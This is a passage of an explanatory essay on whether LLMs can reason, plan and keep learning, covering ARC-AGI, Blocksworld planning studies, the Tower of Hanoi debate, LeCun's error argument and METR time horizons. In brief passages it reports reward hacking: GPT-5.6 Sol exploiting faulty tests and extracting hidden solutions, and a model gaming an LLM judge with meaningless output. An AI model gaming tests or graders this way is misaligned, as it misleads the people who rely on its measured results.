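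There are reasons to discount the comparison somewhat. About a fifth of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. People who saw digits instead of colours might also have noticed numerical patterns. When the models received pictures, their accuracy instead understated their grasp of the rules. With Python tools, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of tasks but the correct grid for only 29%.

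A preliminary test of GPT-5.2 supports the suspicion that models rely on the usual digits. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as @ and #, accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Since the symbols don't change the puzzles, part of the original score must have depended on the familiar notation. The model still kept most of its accuracy, and its 65% on ARC-AGI-1 is about the human average on the same tasks.

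Beger, Yi and Mitchell then asked whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule behind it in other ways. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new examples obeyed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. These three models and two open-weight ones passed all five tests on only 21–58% of tasks. On 50 new tasks that the team wrote, the figure was 1–8%.

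Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. One that passed each test 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people pass all five. The more telling result is that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which a person who understood the rule would seldom do.

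Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found evidence more favourable to the models in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids, and tried them on models whose weights are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of tasks. If the errors had been spread at random across grids, a model with 63% accuracy would have got all ten right on only 1% of tasks. A model that got one grid right was therefore much more likely to get the others in that task right, as one would expect if it had often found a rule that works. The models' internal activity also grouped tasks by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes differed greatly. It reflected broader concepts, such as containment, less well. These models had abstractions, though not always the ones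 the designers intended.

None of these studies tested Astra or Opus 5. The studies show that accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 overstated how well earlier reasoning models understood the puzzles. But the kind of shortcuts those models used would help less in ARC-AGI-3, where a model that misunderstands the rules soon wastes moves.

### Price and practice

High scores might also reflect heavy spending. In December 2024, o3's high-effort run scored 12 percentage points higher than its low-effort run but used 172 times as much computing power. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each they completed.

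Chollet's formula leaves out computing cost, which he mentions only as a possible addition, so a learner that needs expensive computing can still count as efficient by his definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots cost beside score because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. However, higher spending does not explain the recent results very well. Astra's better scores mostly came from its cheaper runs, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6's cost per task on the first two versions was negligible, according to Alberto.

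Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious rival explanation. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The model still hasn't seen the private test puzzles, but they now resemble puzzles it has trained on. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, by accident or design. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta, their colours in ARC, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Practice raises P in the formula, giving the model more extensive priors than the test assumes. By Chollet's 2019 condition, its score should then not count as a measure of intelligence.

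The foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to resist this by publishing only 25 of the games and giving the private ones different mechanics. But the format has been public since March, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, and both explanations may be right.

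Whether Astra had such practice is not public. If it did, the practice must have taught it something fairly general, since the private games have different rules from the published ones and Astra still had to work out each goal for itself. People also bring practice to the test, since many of the testers in San Francisco had presumably played video games. The difference is in how much practice each had, and nobody outside the companies can measure that.

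The practice explanation is only a limited objection to the LLM route, because it implies that developers can teach a model almost any kind of task for which they can generate examples and check the answers. That could be enough to reach AGI if AGI is defined by paid work and enough of that work can be checked. It would not satisfy Chollet, who wants a system that can handle tasks its developers did not foresee. A clean test of that ability requires a format that no developer has seen, so each new format can provide one only until it is released.

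## Planning, and errors that build up over long tasks

ARC-AGI-3 rewards reaching a goal in few moves, so it partly measures planning. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on automated planning for decades before LLMs, tests planning on its own. He gives the model all the rules in advance, so it doesn't have to discover them, and asks for a list of actions that leads to the goal. Until late 2024, LLMs did badly at this even with a handful of toy blocks, but newer models have overturned most of the early results on planning. Yann LeCun argues more broadly that every step of any long task carries some risk of error, so failure becomes almost certain over enough steps. His argument depends on how often a system can notice and repair its mistakes, which varies greatly from task to task.

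### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If s is the set of facts that hold now, taking action a produces a new state:

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), allowed only if pre(a) ⊆ s

Here pre(a) is the set of preconditions, del(a) the facts the action makes false, and add(a) the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before that action and the goal holds at the end. A short program can check a plan by repeating this calculation for every step. Finding a plan is harder, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

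In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

| Step | Plain wording | Disguised wording | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | All three blocks are on the table |
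| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A is on B, which is on C |

A solver that begins with the first half of the goal clears A and stacks it on B, but then cannot lift B without undoing that step. Even a problem this small therefore requires some thought about the order of the steps.

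The disguised wording comes from Mystery Blocksworld, in which Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. The rules are the same, so a program that only manipulates symbols solves both versions in the same way. As with arithmetic in base 9, a sharp drop in accuracy on the disguised version would suggest that a model relies on remembered text instead of the stated rules.

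### Five blocks at most

Kambhampati's group introduced its benchmark in *PlanBench* (2022) and has run it on new models ever since. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ordinary LLMs with o1-preview on 600 problems of three to five blocks, each solvable in 2 to 16 steps. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| System | Plain | Mystery wording | Random strings as names |
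|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary LLMs failed almost completely on the disguised problems. People would probably find these harder too, but that doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the researchers told it how to translate the disguised words back into plain ones. It could solve 35% of the plain problems, and LLMs are generally good at translation.

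Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged that o1-preview's results were a large advance. They had described earlier LLMs as approximate retrievers of text and now called o1 an approximate reasoner. Their follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found the same pattern in a second domain with more possible actions at each step, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones. But its accuracy fell quickly as plans became longer. It solved 24% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps. The version they tested also seemed to have a cap on how much reasoning it could write, which may have lowered its scores on the longer problems.

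Using o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer, with a guarantee that the plan was correct.

### Against the competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most thorough later test. The three planning researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lift control and deliveries by truck. Some Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and an independent program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. Two of the researchers had helped write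 Scorpion Maidu, one of the competition's winners, so they had no obvious reason to favour the LLMs.

| System | Plain problems solved, of 360 | Solved with random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

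Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on the plain problems is small and uneven. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. Using the best of the study's three classical planners for each domain, chosen with hindsight, would have solved 253 problems in total. The test also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners remain far ahead at finding the shortest one. They also use a tiny fraction of the computing power.

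Disguising the problems once caused near-total failure, but it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only about 6%. Corrêa and colleagues searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised the disguised domains. It consistently identified four from their structure, recognising Sokoban, for example, from a grid on which something pushes something else. It never identified the other four. The disguise lowered its score by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the score should have fallen more in the domains it did not recognise.

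The claim that LLMs cannot plan is therefore wrong for the models of 2026, at least for problems with fully stated rules. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are still language models, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to training for reasoning. This supports the extended claim about the LLM route but fits the scaling-only claim poorly.

### Whether a model can check its own plan

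An LLM may return a plan that looks finished but breaks a rule, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 plain problems. Anyone who wants to act on an LLM's plan therefore needs to know whether it is sound, and Kambhampati has long argued that LLMs cannot verify their own plans. This could be true even of a model that plans well.

In 2023 and 2024 Kambhampati's group tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by judging them and trying again. The usual argument against him is that it should, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. GPT-4 approved most of its faulty Blocksworld plans. On graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour, it got fewer answers right with self-criticism than in a single attempt, because it rejected some correct ones. When a reliable program did the checking,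 accuracy rose substantially, even if the program reported only that an answer was wrong. The gain therefore came mostly from stopping once an answer was correct, rather than from useful criticism. Valmeekam and colleagues report that an LLM paired with such a checker reached 82% on part of the PlanBench set.

They also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with goals that no plan could reach. It identified 27 as unsolvable, produced a complete but incorrect plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, it identified 16% of the unsolvable problems and also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable.

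Corrêa and colleagues' study has no comparable figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a separate program checked the plans and every problem had a solution. However, several of the models' valid plans were longer than 200 steps, and a system can hardly write that many legal steps without tracking the state accurately, which is most of the work of checking a plan. Self-checking has probably improved along with planning, but it is still not guaranteed to be correct.

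### What the written steps reveal

Kambhampati also objects to treating a reasoning model's written steps as a record of how it found its answer. Marcus summarises this work in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, writing that the steps do not always match what the model does and that steps that look correct can precede a wrong answer. In a 2025 experiment, Kambhampati's group trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. Transformers trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps.

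The maze experiment shows that intermediate text can help a network for reasons unrelated to its meaning. It does not show that the text contributes nothing in large models, whose accuracy on planning rose sharply once developers trained them to write it. A calculation can also depend on its written steps even if they do not fully describe it. Kambhampati's view is fairly moderate. He told Marcus that reasoning models learn to approximate running an algorithm, and that they are not useless just because they do not learn any one algorithm reliably.

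His objection does weaken one piece of evidence in the models' favour. Corrêa and colleagues inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning that it had not recognised four of the disguised domains. If that reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, the model may have recognised those domains even though the text doesn't show it.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known attack on reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger without a change of rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1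 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore:

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, versions without extended reasoning did as well or better with less computation. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Marcus inferred that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

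Critics found faults in the first version of the paper. It included towers of more than 12 discs, and 13 discs need 8,191 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, listing the solution once would take over 80,000 tokens, but the models had a limit of 64,000. The prompt also told them to write out the full list while thinking, so they would often have had to write it twice. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models lost marks for not solving it. The revised paper drops the taller towers and the larger crossings.

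These faults do not explain the remaining failures. Listing the 255 moves for eight discs twice would take about 5,000 tokens. The models' first illegal move also tended to come early, at around move 40 with eight discs. In River Crossing, accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Random token sampling was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs, whereas with random sampling it solved 18% of attempts at that size.

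*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a different objection, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each requires almost no decision. The *Comment* reports that in a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models wrote a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle with very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for this puzzle are common in training data, and that letting models use tools would conceal whether they can reason. A program for a famous puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, but an agent that can write and run one has solved the problem, and the extended claim is about such agents.

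Another weakness, which Marcus himself acknowledges, is that many people also fail with eight discs. He replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher standard than matching people.

The paper's results still support a narrower conclusion than the one it drew, which is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred simple steps, even when they had the algorithm. Corrêa and colleagues found that later models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, which counts against the paper's suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Their study did not include the Tower of Hanoi, so it does not show how far the limit on that puzzle has moved.

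### LeCun's exponential

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that such failures follow from the way LLMs generate text. Each token depends on those before it, so one mistake can put the rest of the answer on the wrong track. If every step has an independent chance e of going wrong beyond repair, the chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun concludes that tuning alone cannot fix the problem and that a different design is needed.

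The arithmetic is correct, but it also implies that small improvements in accuracy greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. If e is the error rate per step, the number of steps that a system completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which is about 69 steps when e is 1%, 693 when it is 0.1%, and 6,931 when it is 0.01%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to explain why progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long.

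GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for one of Corrêa and colleagues' lift problems. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of this would be about 1 in 35 million, so its error rate on this kind of problem must have been far below 1%. Its usual error rate can't be inferred from this plan, because the plan was the longest of many and its steps were repetitive.

The weaker premise in LeCun's argument is that mistakes can't be repaired. If a system makes an error at 1% of steps but fixes 95% of its errors before they do harm, its rate of uncorrected errors is 0.05%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 61%. Testing the work at intervals helps even more. If the system works in ten blocks of 100 steps and redoes any block that fails a reliable test, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average at the original 1% error rate. The system will almost certainly finish eventually,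 after about 2,700 steps instead of 1,000. Programmers and coding agents work this way when they run tests after each change.

Both calculations assume that the system can detect and undo errors. This is often possible in software work, but an agent cannot take back a payment or an email it has sent. Recovery also depends on training. Of the Manhattan route networks, only the one trained on random walks usually recovered from a wrong turn. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) compared samples of failed runs and found that newer agents were much better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action.

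Errors are not independent either, and the evidence on this point partly supports LeCun. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could fail, and found that the models were more likely to make a mistake when the record of their earlier turns contained mistakes. Using larger models did not reduce this effect, but letting models reason before each answer did.

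Apple's results similarly suggest that the risk of error per move grew with the size of the puzzle. According to Marcus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, which take 127 moves, and almost none of the eight-disc puzzles, which take 255. If each move had carried the same independent risk, a model that solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles would have solved about 64% of the eight-disc ones. Sinha and colleagues' distinction between reasoning and execution could also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since the model may already have known what to do but failed to carry it out.

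### From steps to hours

Most work does not divide into countable steps. METR's time horizon replaces the number of steps with the time that a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation aims to run an agent six times on each task in its suite, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the success rates:

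P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which the curve passes 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that carries LeCun's assumption over to time. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves with each additional stretch of length h:

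P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. One would expect this *constant hazard* if a task consisted of many steps that could each end the attempt. It can be tested at other success rates, since the 80% horizon should be h · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 of h, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of h.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter. Ord's curve, which assumes a constant hazard, would make the 80% horizon only about three times shorter, at 93 minutes. The model therefore failed on short tasks much more often than the curve predicts from its performance on long ones. Kwa and colleagues had found a smaller deviation in the same direction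 for other models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant risk of failure in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter that lets the risk per minute rise or fall, and for every model the best fit was a risk that falls the longer the agent goes without failing. If that is right, LeCun's exponential overstates the chance of failure on long tasks.

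### Two ways to get the same curve

Neither the single comparison nor the general pattern is strong enough evidence for that conclusion, because the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) warned in March that its curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternatives would raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% and cut their 50% horizons by as much as 35%. On METR's newer suite, Opus 4.5's horizons are about 49 minutes and 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives a ratio of 0.17. Applying both maximum adjustments would raise it to 0.51. The 95% interval for the 80% horizon, 21 to 105 minutes, also includes the 95 minutes that a constant hazard predicts.

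Even a perfectly measured curve could mislead, because it combines many different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure is constant within every task. Over the whole set, it succeeds 80% of the time at about 21 minutes and 50% of the time at about 111 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the successes at longer durations come from the tasks with the longer half-life. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

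Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's curve gives a ratio of 0.25 or less, as it does for Opus 4.5 on both suites, the curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Zhao goes further by using repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task with length t and half-life h both succeed is 2^(−2t/h), the same as the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This holds even if half-lives differ among tasks, provided the mix of half-lives is the same at every length. If the risk fell during a task, two successes would be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. In METR's newer data, the median ratio between the two lengths was only about 1.6. Zhao found no model whose ratio was clearly above two. For the five strongest models in the older data, the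 ratio was clearly below two, which would fit a risk that rises as mistakes compound.

The same result would appear if a task's difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time a person needs for it. METR's data cannot separate these explanations, because each task comes in only one length. The finding also disappears for all of the ten strongest models in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that METR had timed people on. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked it. It gives good reason to doubt that agents' risk of failure falls during a task, but only weak evidence that it rises.

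### How far to trust the newest horizons

By 2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR now warns on its page that measurements above that length are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had exploited faults in the tests or extracted hidden solutions. METR does not consider any of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do.

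High reliability is even harder to measure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord notes that METR's and Hamilton's curves fit the data about equally well but give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20. So nobody knows how long a task an agent can handle when one failure in a hundred is too many.

The horizons also do not apply to other kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent uses a computer through its visual display. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also as new to each task as the agent was.

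Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with records that Google and OpenAI released of their own staff's use of agents. He puts the 80% horizon on this internal work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR timed newcomers to the code, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and the two companies' tasks are not a random sample, but they are real work by people who know how to use the models.

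Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Agents need feedback to correct their errors. A coding agent learns within seconds that a test has failed, while an agent that misunderstands what a colleague wanted may build on the mistake for hours. LeCun's formula describes the first situation poorly and fits the second better.

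## Learning from experience after training

Using an LLM does not change its weights. An LLM agent that misunderstands a colleague's request can often recover once the colleague explains, but it may make the same mistake the next day unless someone saves the explanation. Richard Sutton thinks this makes LLMs the wrong starting point for building an intelligent machine. Other critics see it as a hard engineering problem that developers will eventually solve.

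### Weights, context and notes

A model's context is everything it receives as input, and it grows as the model works. For each token of context, the model computes and stores numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. A new session starts without these numbers. Notes saved in a file remain available, but the model has to read them back in as text.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that a model's context is like working memory, while its weights are like a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Patel supported this with a calculation. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has roughly 0.07 bits of weight storage for each training token. In use, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token of context, which is about 35 million times as much.

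That ratio compares storage, not learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information, and most of the 320 kilobytes stored for it must come from what the weights already contain. Karpathy's comparison is still consistent with the familiar experience that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context than from memory.

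### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring reward. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen next. He does not count predicting tokens as a goal, because it does not influence the world. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong, so nothing that happens during use can correct the model. He concludes that imitation cannot even supply useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be an initial belief that one can later check.

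The first step of Sutton's argument understates what pretraining involves. A training document often contains both sides of a conversation, or a command and the computer's response, and the model has to predict all of it. When Patel said that an LLM can predict how a user will reply, Sutton accepted that it would answer correctly if asked, but denied that this was a real prediction, because the model would not change if the user then said something else. His objection had shifted from what LLMs predict to whether they learn from being wrong.

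Training with rewards also gives a model a goal. Patel cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton conceded that these models had, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. Sutton treated mathematics as an exception because it is a matter of computation, whereas in the physical world people have to learn the consequences of actions by observing them. But the exception is hard to limit to mathematics, because a coding agent also observes the results of the programs it runs.

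Sutton had been more generous five months earlier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, wrote that the move to learning from experience may already have begun with language models (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Their main example is AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a program that checks proofs. Imitation was a useful starting point in that case. Silver and Sutton also judged existing technology, with suitable algorithms, a strong enough foundation for this kind of learning.

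Silver and Sutton mainly criticise rewards based on people's opinions. If an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the system cannot discover advice that is better than the expert realises. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or someone's opinion of a cake after eating it. They imagine a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. It might have explained physical events by spirits, and only observation and experiment could have led it to a better explanation.

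Karpathy described a training run in which an ungrounded reward went wrong. An LLM was judging another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as correct. Proof checkers and software tests are much harder to fool, though agents sometimes exploit faulty tests. Where a program can measure the outcome, then, reward training supplies both a goal and feedback from the world, but only until training ends.

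Sutton's argument is strongest on learning after training. He holds that the world is far too large for any training set to cover, a view he calls the big world hypothesis. Nobody can teach a model in advance what one particular client likes, so the model has to learn it on the job. Most defenders of LLMs would agree, but they dispute whether the learning has to take place in the weights. Sutton's own statements differ on this point. A footnote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* says that an agent may adapt by any means, including "in-context based on feedback from the environment". A year later, in the venture capital firm Sequoia's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer suggested that chatbots' memories and in-context learning might count as such learning, and Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

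Sutton had by then founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning, so he now has a financial interest in whether such agents succeed. The two were less hostile to pretraining than Sutton had been in 2025. Javed said developers could do as much of it as they liked, provided learning continued afterwards. Silver's new company plans to use no pretraining at all, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin.

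### The saxophone lesson and the missing sleep

Patel, a podcaster rather than a researcher, bases his version of the objection on his own use of the models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to make LLMs edit transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and said they stayed at that level. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

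He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play this way, because much of the skill can't be written down. Even in software, where most things can be, he found that when a summary left out the reason for an improvement he had worked out with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent would undo the improvement.

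Karpathy thinks LLMs lack a stage like sleep. People seem to turn some of each day's experience into lasting changes in the brain, whereas an LLM starts every session from the same point. He suggests that a model could review what happened, write practice material about it, and train a small set of extra weights for each user. But a model's reflections on the same text are all much alike, so although each looks reasonable on its own, too much training on them makes the model worse.

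He was not working for a leading AI company when he said this. He had left OpenAI and started an education company, Eureka Labs (Fortune, 2026), and he did not join Anthropic's pretraining team until May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). He also called the problems tractable and guessed that solving them would take about a decade, so he was not predicting that the LLM route would fail.

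### How new lessons damage old ones

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new destroys what a network had already learned.

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a document needs a summary at the top. It has one weight for each possible feature and adds up the weights of the features the document has. A score of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The network first learns that reports for the board need a summary, then that reports for clients do not. Each training step changes the weights of the features present by equal amounts.

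| Stage | Weight for "report" | Weight for "board" | Weight for "client" | Board report (should be 1) | Client report (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After board reports | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After client reports only | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After both kinds together | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The two tasks do not conflict, since the last row satisfies both. But when the network trains only on client reports, nothing in the data keeps the weight that the tasks share from changing. If the network then learned the same lesson for two more kinds of reader, each with its own new feature, the score for board reports would drop to 0.56. In an LLM, a great many tasks share the same weights.

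Developers prevent this by mixing old examples with new ones when they retrain a model. Unlike continual learning, retraining requires the developer to keep or recreate the old data, choose the new data and run the training separately from the model's use. Every user then receives the same updated model. An employee who learns something from a client on Monday can apply it on Tuesday without repeating all their schooling.

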